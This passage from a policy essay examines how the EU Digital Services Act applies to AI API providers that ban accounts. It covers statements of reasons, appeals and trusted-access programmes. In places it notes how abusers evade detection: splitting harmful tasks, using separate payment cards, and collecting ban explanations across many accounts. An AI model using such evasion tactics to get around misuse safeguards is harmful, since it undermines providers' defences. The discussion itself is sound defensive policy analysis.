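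The EU's Digital Services Act requires more detail from the companies it covers. Under Article 17, a hosting service, which stores information at its users' request, must send the user a statement of reasons when it suspends or closes an account over information the user provided. The statement is due by the time the restriction starts, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. No statement is required if the company has no contact details for the user, or if the information is deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which includes much spam.

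*Article 17*, an unofficial guide, says that the statement must describe the action and the reasons and facts behind it, and disclose any automated decision-making. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) adds that the statement must be easy to understand and must explain how to seek redress.

This doesn't clearly require a company to publish its thresholds, but sometimes the fact that explains a decision is also the signal used to detect misuse. Suppose a provider closes an account because it shares a payment card with 300 banned accounts. If the provider mentions the card, whoever runs those accounts will use separate cards next time, but if it doesn't, an honest customer whose card number was stolen can't explain what happened.

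#### Does the law reach AI APIs?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026) explains that ChatGPT qualifies because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, such as independent audits. The designation doesn't settle whether the DSA covers a customer who uses the API to write code.

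That depends largely on whether an AI service counts as hosting. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT does, because it stores what users type and couldn't work as users expect otherwise. An LSE blog post notes that the answer depends on what "stored" means, since a model may hold a prompt in memory only briefly. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) is more doubtful about fitting generative AI into the law, because users provide only the prompt and the model produces the answer.

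An API probably fits the definition less well than ChatGPT does. A customer with zero data retention has asked the provider not to store anything, and a provider that keeps prompts for 30 days to detect misuse does so mainly for its own reasons. An API feature that saves a customer's files would fit better.

The companies' reports are consistent with this view. OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT, the developer forum and the Sora video service, but not the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of its Claude.ai chat service. The reports reflect the companies' interpretations, and a court could disagree.

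Even if an API counted as hosting under the DSA, some blocked users would get no explanation from the provider. A provider that blocks an end user by a hashed safety identifier usually has no contact details for that person, so only the business using the API can tell them. The DSA's rights to an internal appeal and outside review apply to online platforms, which make users' information available to the public, whereas most API prompts stay private.

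Companies such as Cloudflare do much of their bot detection in content delivery networks, which carry and temporarily store traffic for websites. Husovec explains that a content delivery network doesn't have to justify its decisions or hear appeals the way a platform does.

### Can an appeal keep the signal secret?

A provider can tell a customer what conduct it flagged without revealing the threshold for flagging or how it compares accounts. For example, it could say that the account asked for working attack code against three named companies in the first week of March, and that a person confirmed the automated flag. The customer could then send a contract showing that those companies had ordered a security test.

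This is harder when the provider bans an account for being linked to others. The provider could tell the customer that it believes one operator runs all the accounts, and invite them to prove their identity and explain their work. But an honest customer may not guess which coincidence needs explaining. A reviewer who can see the secret evidence could ask about it indirectly, for instance by requesting a list of everyone who pays for or uses the account.

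An independent reviewer could also examine the evidence in confidence. Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified under the DSA, does something similar for social media users. It asks the platform for the content behind a decision and judges whether the platform followed its own rules. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how much this depends on the platform's cooperation. By March 2026, the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about account suspensions, but had got the content it needed and made a decision in fewer than 150. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of those.

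In most of the other suspension cases, platforms were unable or unwilling to send the content. Some said they couldn't find it, and others sent only the text of the user's profile. The centre then decides in the user's favour by default, but its decisions aren't binding, so a platform can withhold the evidence and keep the account closed.

AI bans would also be harder to review. The centre asks for the last piece of content that broke the rules, but a ban for distillation or for splitting up a harmful task may rest on thousands of harmless-looking requests. The reviewer would need the whole pattern and someone able to interpret it, and with zero data retention the prompts would no longer exist. The centre took 65 days on average, and a delay that long could ruin a small company whose product runs on the API. A provider could restore limited access during an appeal, perhaps with a low rate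 limit and no help with hacking or biology.

Operators of abusive accounts can also use appeals to learn what the provider knows. If the provider explains every ban in detail, someone with 1,000 accounts can collect 1,000 explanations. The provider could instead give detailed reasons only after an identity check, or answer appeals from linked accounts together. Either approach would slow down some honest customers, but far fewer than withholding reasons from everyone would.

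### Trusted access and who it leaves out

Trusted access lets a provider check whether some uses are legitimate before the customer starts work. A toxin researcher or security tester shows the provider who they are and what they do, and then gets answers that the provider refuses to unverified customers. OpenAI already runs such a programme for cybersecurity work.

If 80% of legitimate security questions came from customers a provider had checked, using the probe's looser setting for those customers and the stricter one for everyone else would reduce the share of legitimate questions flagged from 5.73% to about 2.7%. The probe would still catch 78.7% of harmful questions from unchecked accounts, but it would catch a smaller share of those from a dishonest employee or someone who had stolen a trusted account.

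The unchecked 20% would get nearly three times as many false flags as the trusted customers. This group would probably include students, freelance security researchers, and scientists at institutions the provider doesn't know. A university with a legal department can supply documents and sign a contract much more easily than they can. The programme could therefore give established institutions a lasting advantage in research, even if independent applicants are equally honest.

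Cloudflare raises a similar concern about the web, where systems for proving something about a visitor can end up excluding people. For example, websites that required an Apple or Google account would shut out anyone without one. Cloudflare judges any new method by whether anyone in the world could still get access with a device and browser they had built themselves.

Cloudflare supports Privacy Pass, a system in which an issuer checks something about a visitor and gives them tokens that websites can't trace back to them. A professional association could perhaps use such tokens to vouch for freelance security testers without telling the AI provider their names. But Cloudflare concedes that nobody can cancel tokens already issued to a person who starts to misbehave. That may be acceptable for routine security work, but for work on dangerous pathogens, a provider has good reason to insist on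 knowing who is responsible.

An institution's name is also limited evidence of purpose. The bird-flu researcher worked at a credible institution, and many Biopreparat scientists presumably had excellent credentials. But an institution can provide someone besides the applicant who is responsible for the work and whom the provider can contact if it looks wrong.

Independent applicants could supply that assurance in other ways. A freelance tester could submit a client's written permission to test particular systems, or a record of flaws they had responsibly reported. A student could name a supervisor. The provider could then grant access only for the applicant's project and only until a set date. Staff would have to judge many of these applications individually, so independent applicants would probably still wait longer than a large university.
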